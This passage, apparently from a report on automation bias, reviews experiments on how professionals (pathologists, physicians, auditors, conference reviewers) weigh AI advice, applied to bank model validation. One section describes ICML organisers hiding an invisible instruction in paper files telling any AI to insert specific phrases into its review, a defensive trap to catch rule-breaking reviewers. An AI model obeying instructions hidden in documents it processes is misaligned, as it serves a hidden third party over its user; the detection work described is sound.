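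The same problem affects the figure for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. The study reports that both groups did this in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But if the advice was right in only about half of the trials, participants must have rejected it almost every time it was right. More likely, the count includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

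The cadets' better result is encouraging for validators, who are also trained to question what they are told, but training may not be the cause. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%. That is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by switching answers. However, the cadets still did better after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Another possible cause is that AI was much more familiar in 2025, when the cadets took part, than in 2022, when the public did.

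The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

In one experiment, more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed work that already had a wrong grade, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or another teacher. The teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the grade was too generous, the label made no measurable difference, according to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module that summarises the study. A generous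 grade is the closer parallel to wrongly approving a model, so the experiment gives little reason to think that validators would challenge a lenient AI less than a lenient colleague.

### Pathologists under time pressure

The pathology experiment described earlier also recorded people's own answers first. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Earlier medical studies found between 6% and 11%. Here too, the total includes cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so 7% is not the chance that an expert with the right answer will switch to a wrong one after bad advice.

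Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. There were 19 harmful switches in each half, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The weight experts gave to the AI's estimate also rose with the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Pathologists who were confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were confident while using it relied on it more. Agreeing with the AI may make people confident, so a head of validation shouldn't treat a validator's certainty about an AI-assisted verdict as a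 sign of independent thought.

However, the pathologists switched sides to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 estimates, counting both helpful and harmful switches. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the main bias, because the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted them, right or wrong.

### Doctors and planted errors

Diagnosis resembles validation more than cell counting does, because a doctor has to weigh conflicting evidence and justify a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations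 unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If accuracy on the other three was unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

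The trial's main weakness is that everyone had access to AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. The flawed advice left the second group worse off than having no AI if unaided physicians would have scored 80% on these cases, but better off if they would have scored 70%.

An earlier trial did include physicians without AI, and it found under-reliance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access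 gained almost nothing from a tool that was better than they were. The 74% can't be used as the baseline missing from the Pakistan trial, because the participants and cases were different.

Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

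*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the most alarming figures, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. These gaps reflect the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, and the researchers had invented the AI's suggestions. But the experts' fall of nearly 37 points is large enough to take seriously, and validators could easily come to trust a bank's tool in the same way if it were right about its first ten models.

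### Checking an AI's reading of a document

When an AI tool tabulates a developer's evidence, the validator has a different task, comparing each extracted claim with its source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar task with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and four of the last seven were wrong.

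Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. A validator might similarly notice that a tool has copied 5,000 online loans as 50,000, but miss that it has misjudged what such a small sample means for the scorecard.

Deference may not explain the 31%, though. In another table the suggestion was correct, but participants had to know two ways to report emissions to see this, and only 21% got it right. Most rejected good advice because they didn't understand the subject. Everyone in the experiment received suggestions, so the results can't show how many of the missed errors the AI label caused. The figures for each kind of error also come from very few tables. Specialist validators should do better on conceptual errors in areas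 they know, but may perform like the online workers in areas they don't.

The experiment also made disagreeing harder for half the participants, who had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Validators face a similar imbalance if a tool drafts the report, because they have to write a new finding to object but may only have to sign to agree. Some of the objections this discourages would have been mistaken, so the harm depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one, as worked out earlier.

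Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether a participant's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Early mistakes by a tool may therefore do little to make its users more cautious.

### Evidence that the bias is weaker, or runs the other way

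Studies of automation bias have had mixed results, and the choice of participants may be one reason. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations. It counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not, although the list of nine includes one study twice. Many of the studies that found bias had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In others, experts did unfamiliar work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did the kind of task they normally do, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type.

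Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to care about a task accept what the AI recommends. This is plausible, and if so, validators should be less susceptible because they have professional reputations to protect. But the experts also knew more than the online workers, and a comparison of a dozen studies can't separate the effects of knowledge and motivation. The radiologists followed wrong advice even though they were doing their own kind of work, but no patient would suffer for their mistakes. The review also notes that most studies that found bias asked people to predict an outcome from incomplete information. Validators do the same when they approve a scorecard for online customers the bank has not yet dealt with.

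*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

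The losses mostly suggest that people relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. A person who always accepts the AI's answer gets the same score as the AI, so people do worse than a stronger AI only if they overrule it when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong. In one of the experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In a bird identification task in the same study, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

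For a bank, the value of a validator's challenge therefore depends on whether the validator or the tool is better at finding the fault in question. Within a single file, the tool could be better at spotting inconsistent figures across 200 pages, and the validator better at realising that online borrowers need a separate test. The overall scores also give missed faults and false alarms equal weight, which a bank would not.

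Newer AI has not changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors the agents made.

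The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Other differences between the studies may explain the better results, but the finding gives a bank some reason to have the tool trace evidence and the validator judge severity.

### How far this applies to validators

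These experiments give good reason to expect that some validators will follow some wrong recommendations, but we can't estimate from them how many will. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft, about a minute to check an emissions figure and 12 or 13 minutes to diagnose a patient. Validators have longer, so they can rerun a back-test or question the developer, which should make bad advice easier to resist. The pathologists relied more on AI under a countdown, which supports this.

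But extra time helps only if the validator uses it to look for problems. The online workers spent almost exactly as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones. A better tool could also make people less careful. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If a good tool cuts a three-week validation to three days, the bank will probably count the saved time as a success, but the validator might otherwise have spent some of that time having doubts.

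Validators also can't check a verdict as quickly as the students could glance at a gauge. This could increase deference, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check. The experiments would also be harder to repeat with validators, since competent people may disagree about a verdict. A specific fault is easier to score, such as the invented scorecard's understatement of defaults among online borrowers. Researchers could count how many validators find this fault with and without an AI recommendation to approve.

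Finally, validators have to give written reasons, but that may help less than banks expect. The physicians also cited evidence for and against each diagnosis, which counted toward their scores, and the planted errors still lowered those scores. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' simulator study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias*, found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

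When they explained their decisions, some of the pilots also remembered instrument readings that had never appeared. A validator who writes up their reasons a week after reading the tool's draft could make the same mistake in good faith. A written reason is therefore better evidence of challenge if it cites something the draft did not contain, such as the result of a separate back-test on the 1,000 online loans.

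## Experiments with auditors, whose work most resembles validation

Of the professionals researchers have tested with AI advice, financial auditors probably do the work closest to a validator's. An auditor checking a bank's accounts must decide, for example, whether the bank has set aside enough money for loans it expects to go bad. Management calculates this allowance for loan losses and may prefer a small one, because that raises reported profit. The auditor tests the data and assumptions behind the figure, as a validator tests a developer's scorecard. Auditing standards also require auditors to compare the previous year's estimates with actual results, partly to detect bias by management, according to *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*. This comparison is the equivalent of back-testing. When an estimate is too technical, auditors can ask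 a valuation specialist in their own firm for an independent figure, and audit firms are building AI systems that can provide one.

Auditing and model validation also differ. The client pays the audit firm and can replace it, whereas a bank employs both the validator and the developer. Auditors work under detailed professional standards and can face lawsuits. They judge one figure at one date and can propose changing it by any amount. A validator judges a whole method that the bank will keep using, and chooses from only a few verdicts.

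### When the AI disagrees with management

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors respond differently to an independent figure when it comes from an AI. The 2019 working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the design and results in detail. The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Only 4% had worked with AI on an audit.

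Each participant played the auditor in charge of an invented client, Heartland National Bank. The audit firm's analysis implied that the allowance was $28 million too low. The disagreement was about the value of the property that secured the bank's loans. Both sides agreed that the values should go up, because property prices were rising quickly and many appraisals were out of date. The audit firm had consulted three price indices, but management had used only the two most aggressive, which made the loans look safer. Management was confident in its method and preferred no adjustment. Participants then proposed an adjustment to the allowance.

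The researchers varied two things. Half the participants read that the firm's figure came from its human valuation specialists, and half that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The evidence was identical, and the case materials described both sources as reasonably accurate and approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how structured management's process was. In the structured version, management applied detailed market data uniformly to every property. In the other, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment and a variety of methods. Management's property values were the same in both. The average proposed adjustments, in millions of dollars, were:

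| Source of the firm's figure | Less structured process | More structured process |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 22.13 | 19.81 |
| AI system | 19.94 | 11.20 |

When management's process was structured, auditors proposed adjustments that were $8.6 million smaller if the opposing figure came from AI rather than a human specialist, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. In effect, they moved 71% of the way from management's figure to the specialist's, but only 40% of the way when the same figure came from AI. When the process was less structured, the gap was $2.2 million, which could easily be due to chance.

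A structured process can be just as biased as an unstructured one, since choosing a more favourable index raises the value of every property at once. Auditors nevertheless rated management's evidence more highly when the process was structured, whichever source opposed it, but this led to significantly smaller adjustments only when the opposing source was the AI. If validators behave similarly, they will be most likely to set aside an AI's objection when the developer's file is tidy and systematic. The invented scorecard's file could be tidy and systematic even if it described mostly branch borrowers.

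Participants also doubted the AI's expertise more than the human specialists', and thought management would be harder to persuade with evidence from an AI. Neither doubt explained the result when the researchers adjusted for it. Validators who have to defend an AI-generated finding to a model's developer will probably still recognize the concern about persuasion.

The finding that structure makes the difference is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who failed questions about which version of the case they had read. With them included, the combined effect of AI and structure was no longer statistically significant. Twelve of the 29 came from the group with the AI and the structured process, about a quarter of that group. The general tendency to adjust less on an AI's evidence looks more secure and is the main result in the published paper's abstract.

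The experiment shows that auditors gave the same evidence less weight when they thought a machine had produced it, and so adjusted management's optimistic figure less. It doesn't establish under-reliance, because nobody knows the right allowance for an invented bank.

### Explanations and adaptable algorithms

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, looked for a way to reduce this discount. They recruited 98 audit managers, averaging seven years' experience, to review an invented car and property insurer. Management had reserved $560 million for claims, while the audit firm's specialist, human or AI, estimated $588 million. They disagreed about travel after the pandemic, which management expected to stay 16% below its historical level and the specialist expected to stay 10% below. Some auditors received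 a memo that only outlined the specialist's method and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast.

With the brief memo, managers proposed an average adjustment of $19.2 million on the human specialist's evidence and $12.8 million on the AI's. With the fuller memo, the averages were $15.7 million and $16.7 million, so the gap disappeared. The fuller explanation seems to have made managers trust the AI more and the human less, perhaps because they found more to criticise in the details. But neither change was statistically clear on its own, and the study is small.

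This result modestly supports having a validation tool give specific reasons for each objection. A validator can easily dismiss "insufficient development data", but one who reads that only 5,000 of the 50,000 loans came from the website has something to investigate. The experiment did not test whether detailed reasons would make validators more critical of an AI's approval or more willing to accept it.

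The way a firm describes its AI also affects how much auditors rely on it. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) asked auditors to review a client's valuation of a patent, which differed from the value their own firm's algorithm had produced. The researchers described the algorithm as either learning from new information or fixed, and supplied economic information that made a key input look more or less uncertain. When uncertainty was high, auditors proposed larger adjustments if the evidence came from the learning algorithm than if it came from the fixed one. Greater uncertainty reduced their reliance on the fixed algorithm but not on the learning one.

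A second experiment found the same preference among people playing accounting managers. They estimated the patent's value, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. The Accounting Review published the work in 2025. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a news article from Ulla's university, reports that the researchers recruited these participants online and that they had business degrees.

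Validators may therefore give the least weight to an objection from a tool with fixed rules where the evidence is thinnest, as it is for the invented bank's online borrowers. But calling a tool adaptive doesn't make it more accurate. A tool that keeps changing is also harder for a bank to test, and a validator may be unable to reproduce last month's recommendation. If validators share the auditors' preference, they could trust a tool more than its record justifies because its vendor describes it as adaptive.

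### Why experienced auditors resist

Peecher and colleagues argue in *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025) that audit firms' enthusiasm for digital skills makes experienced auditors feel inadequate, and that the auditors protect themselves by thinking less of advice that relies on AI. This explanation has little to do with the quality of the AI.

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes how they tested this. Experienced auditors ranked their professional skills, mostly putting analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. In a task presented as separate, they reviewed management's discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a present value. A specialist had pointed out that the rate was aggressive. The specialist's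 qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the task, but in some versions the specialist had relied more heavily on AI.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave a specialist's advice less weight when it relied on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not give the AI-reliant advice less weight. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, the participants came from audit firms in the Netherlands and worked on paper under supervision, so distraction is unlikely to explain the results.

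This explanation may fit validators less well. Many of them build and test statistical models for a living, so they are more likely to be strong in data analytics. But a validator whose strength is reading long documents critically could still feel threatened by a language model that does the same in minutes.

Writing about their strengths made auditors more receptive to AI-supported advice in a case where the advice was good. The same exercise might make a validator more receptive to a mistaken approval, so a bank would need to test it on bad recommendations before using it.

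### When the AI agrees with the developer

In every one of these audit cases, the AI's evidence opposed management's figure, and auditors who discounted it ended up closer to management. An approval recommendation puts the AI on the developer's side, so the same attitude to the tool has a different effect:

| | Validator trusts the AI | Validator distrusts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI objects to the model | Pursues a fault they might have missed | May dismiss a real fault |
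| AI approves the model | May drop a sound objection of their own | Relies on their own review |

Distrust of machines can therefore weaken challenge, just as trust in them can. The auditor experiments concern u, the share of objections dismissed in the earlier formula, while the over-reliance found in medicine suggests what could happen when a tool wrongly recommends approval. If a bank only taught its validators to be sceptical of the tool, they might keep raising their own objections but dismiss those the tool raises.

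The auditors always had two conflicting figures in front of them, so they knew there was a dispute to resolve. When the AI's recommendation agrees with the developer, the validator sees no dispute, and even one who distrusts the tool may not look for a fault that neither the developer nor the tool has flagged. The auditors' results therefore don't show that validators would discount an AI's approval by a similar amount.

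Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI clearly endorses management's flawed estimate and auditors decide whether to challenge it. *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022) provides the closest evidence of excessive trust. Auditors were less sceptical of work done by automated tools than of the same work done by a member of the audit team. Prompting them to think of counterarguments reduced the effect, and there was no sign that the lower scepticism carried over to later tasks. The lower scepticism contradicts the idea that auditors are generally averse to machines. One possible reason for it is that accepting completed work is easier than using a machine's figure to challenge a client. But Peters's abstract does not specify whether the automated work supported the client's position, so the experiment can't settle how auditors treat an endorsement.

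Another experiment did start from a flawed figure that favoured the client. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes how 84 auditors reviewed management's valuation of a business unit. Management had concluded that the unit was worth enough to avoid a write-down, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies that inflated the value. They told some auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and told others that the partner thought them not sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

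Auditors who thought the partner wanted less scepticism leaned further towards the client's view if they also believed their tool was sophisticated. This belief made no difference when the partner wanted more scepticism. The tool offered no verdict, so the experiment did not test how people respond to an AI's approval, but it suggests that a respected tool can make people more comfortable reaching the conclusion their boss prefers. In a bank with a backlog of models awaiting approval, a validator might find reasons to trust the tool when it approves a model and to doubt it when it objects.

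Two studies that did not involve AI suggest that some of the problem would arise with any work a validator takes over from someone else. North Carolina State University (2025) describes an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby in which a data test revealed a warning sign of fraud. Of the auditors who had developed the test themselves, 54% said the warning sign called for more work and reported it to their supervisor or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test (AlphaGalileo, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*). The researchers attribute the difference to a weaker sense of ownership among those who inherited it. A validator who receives an AI's back-test also inherits it, and might do less about the 80 online defaults than one who had thought of splitting the loans.

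*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* found that audit staff who received forms already filled in with last year's risk ratings were less accurate at spotting changes in risk than staff who started with blank forms. A pre-filled "approve" or "moderate" could have a similar effect on validators. However, the auditors had reason to start from the old ratings because those had once been correct for that client, while an AI's recommendation on a new model has no such history.

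In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose an experiment in which auditors either complete a loan-loss task themselves or prompt a generative AI to do it. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgment on a later task. This could show whether automation makes people less thorough in general, but not whether they would challenge an AI that had endorsed the client's number.

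The Heartland case would need few changes to provide the missing test. Researchers could leave management's choice of indices in the file and have either the AI or a human specialist call the allowance reasonable, while a third group of auditors received no second opinion. If auditors proposed smaller adjustments after the AI's endorsement than with no second opinion, the endorsement would have weakened their challenge. The group with the human specialist would show whether a colleague's endorsement had the same effect.

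## Field trials of AI-assisted review at scientific conferences

Machine-learning conferences have run the largest trials of AI-assisted expert review. Researchers in this field publish mainly at conferences, which judge full papers much as journals do. A reviewer's work resembles a model validator's. The reviewer reads a long technical document, checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions, writes down the weaknesses and gives a score for or against acceptance. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, weighs several reviews and recommends a decision. The largest conferences now receive more than 20,000 papers a year, enough for organisers to randomly assign different rules on AI and compare the results.

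Conference reviewers work under different conditions from bank model validators. Most are unpaid and handle several papers in a few weeks, while a validator may spend weeks on one model. Each paper has several reviewers, so the others can compensate for one who defers to an AI, but a validator may be the only specialist who reads the file. Conferences also never learn for certain which papers deserved acceptance, whereas a bank eventually sees who defaults. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues note in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) that when two committees judged the same papers for the NeurIPS conference in 2014, they disagreed on about 25% of decisions. Comparing acceptance rates can therefore show whether AI changed reviewers' judgments, but not whether it improved them.

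### ICML 2026: help with reading and wording

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI from reviewing in 2025 and tried two policies in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports the results. The conservative policy prohibited language models at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related research, and to polish text they had written. Reviewers could not ask a model to assess the paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the organisers' top priority was to keep people from delegating the evaluation.

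Neither policy, then, allowed reviewers to get an AI's opinion of the paper. The trial tested something like the tool that tabulates a developer's evidence, not one that recommends approving the scorecard.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and those of 29% of papers did. From the remaining 16,877 papers, the researchers moved a random 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The averages for the two groups were:

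| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The researchers also randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, placing 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. Reviews written under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, while in the comparison of papers they were 7% longer.

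Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher for quality, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The difference halved when the researchers adjusted for review length and disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. A head of validation who judged an AI tool by how full its reports looked could also mistake length for quality.

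The gap in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true difference could still be two or three percentage points. Changes that cancel out would also not show up in the average, for example if an AI's explanation made some papers look better than they were and others look worse. Still, if help with reading had made reviewers noticeably more lenient or severe, the trial should have detected it, provided they followed the rules.

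### Reviewers who broke the rules

In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, many reviewers reported breaking their assigned policy on AI use. Under the conservative policy, 165 of 732 reviewers (22.5%) reported using an AI. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of 425 reviewers reported at least one forbidden use. About 24% had asked for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise, 16% had drafted an outline or part of the review with AI, and 15% had asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used AI to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention.

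*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML put nobody who preferred the permissive policy under the ban, so reviewers had little excuse for breaking it. To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file that human readers could not see. It told any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases came from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the reviews under the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

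Those 795 were only 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the paper and paste the AI's answer directly into their review. The survey excluded the people the organisers had caught, so 22.5% may be an underestimate. But fewer than a tenth of those eligible replied, and the figure depends on the respondents' honesty.

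More than a third of the responding reviewers under ICML's permissive policy broke its limits on AI use. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed, and bank validators could give the same reasons. A bank that lets AI gather evidence but reserves judgment for the validator has a rule much like ICML's. But a bank can supply the tool itself and log validators' queries, whereas ICML left reviewers to use their own tools.

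The breaches also make the trial's results harder to interpret. 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban said they used AI, so AI use differed between the groups by 69 percentage points instead of 100. If using AI changed a reviewer's score, comparing the groups would show only about 69% of that change.

Dividing by 0.69 gives a rough correction. In the same-paper comparison, it widens the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores from (−0.07, 0.07) points to about (−0.10, 0.10), which is still small on a six-point scale. The correction assumes that the randomised reviewers used AI as often as the survey's respondents, and that the policies affected scores only through AI use.

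The result is less reassuring when AI use is measured with a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified 48% of reviews as human-written among people randomised to the ban, and 35% among those randomised to the permissive policy. Dividing the estimated effect by this gap of only 13 percentage points widens the interval to about half a point either way. However, such programs often mistake polished human prose for AI writing, so they are a poor guide to who judged the paper. Kim and colleagues argue that the policies clearly changed how much people used AI, so non-compliance alone can't explain the lack of an effect.

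Neither correction shows what effect an AI's verdict would have. Some reviewers in both groups probably asked an AI for a verdict, but nobody knows how many did or whether they followed it. One respondent admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) asks reviewers who use AI for evidence of independent thought. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who writes or edits a review with AI to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the AI. ICLR can penalise reviewers if the original and final reviews don't match. A dishonest reviewer could still read the AI's answer first and write the "original" afterwards.

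### AAAI-26: a full critique without a verdict

For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) provided an AI-written review, labelled as such, for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review contained no score or recommendation, and each paper still had at least two human reviewers.

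In validation terms, the system drafted the findings and left the verdict to people. But a reader can often guess the verdict from the findings. If a draft lists only two trivial weaknesses, a validator can infer that it favors approval even without an explicit recommendation.

Under AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers could read the AI critique only after they had submitted their own reviews, either once the conference had rejected the paper or during the author response period. Area chairs and other senior committee members could read it as soon as the system produced it, and they used it alongside the human reviews and scores to recommend which papers should go forward. A validator who opens an AI-drafted report before forming a view is closer to the position of these senior members, but has no human reviews to compare it with.

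In a voluntary survey, 47% of responding reviewers and senior members agreed that the AI had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, while 21% disagreed. In the same group, 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Respondents overall, including authors, rated the AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors and raising new points, but thought the AI made more technical errors of its own and nitpicked more. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

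Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference and tested whether the system could find them. Its reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt without the separate steps. They identified 76% of errors of correctness but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. The step devoted to significance had found 53%, so the system dropped some correct criticisms when it compiled the final review. A validator who reads only a tool's finished draft would not see the dropped criticisms.

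An AI created these errors and another AI judged whether the reviews had found them, so the rates may not hold for natural mistakes. But they are more encouraging than the 22% from Alharbi's test as estimates of *a*, the AI's catch rate in the earlier formula. With *a* = 0.64 and the other assumptions unchanged, the validator and the AI would together catch 89% of faults if the validator kept every objection, and 77% if the validator dropped half of the objections that the AI's approval contradicted. The pair would do worse than the validator alone only if the validator dropped more than about three-quarters of those contradicted objections.

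No human reviewers took the same test. Kim and colleagues cite another conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. If conference reviewers usually find so few flaws, an AI has less independent challenge to weaken there than in a well-staffed validation team.

### Why "it didn't change my mind" is weak evidence

Of the reviewers and senior members who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. These answers can't rule out anchoring, though they seem reassuring about respondents' independence.

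People may not notice that an anchor has influenced them. This was a particular risk for the senior members, because many may have read the critique before forming an opinion and so had no earlier judgment to compare with their final one. However, only 129 of the about 1,430 people in these roles who returned questionnaires on AI reviews were senior members, so the 13.8% mostly describes reviewers who had already written their own reviews.

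At ICML, the randomised groups had almost identical confidence in their evaluations, and the same-paper comparison found no difference in review quality. Yet among reviewers who used AI, 57% said it had increased their confidence, and 76% said it had improved their reviews. Non-compliance may explain part of this mismatch, and the survey's respondents chose to take part, but people may also misjudge what AI does for them.

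AAAI could have measured the AI's influence by withholding the AI review from a random set of papers, but every paper received one. Later changes in reviewers' scores can't isolate that influence, because reviewers also saw the other human reviews and the authors' replies. A change also isn't necessarily bad. Some of the 13.8% may have learned of a real error, as the conference hoped.

### ICLR 2025: comments on a finished review

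ICLR reversed the usual order in its 2025 trial by having humans review the papers first and an AI comment on their reviews. The tool, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it sent private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. Thakkar and colleagues did not show the tool the reviewer's scores, and designed it to improve existing criticisms without proposing new ones.

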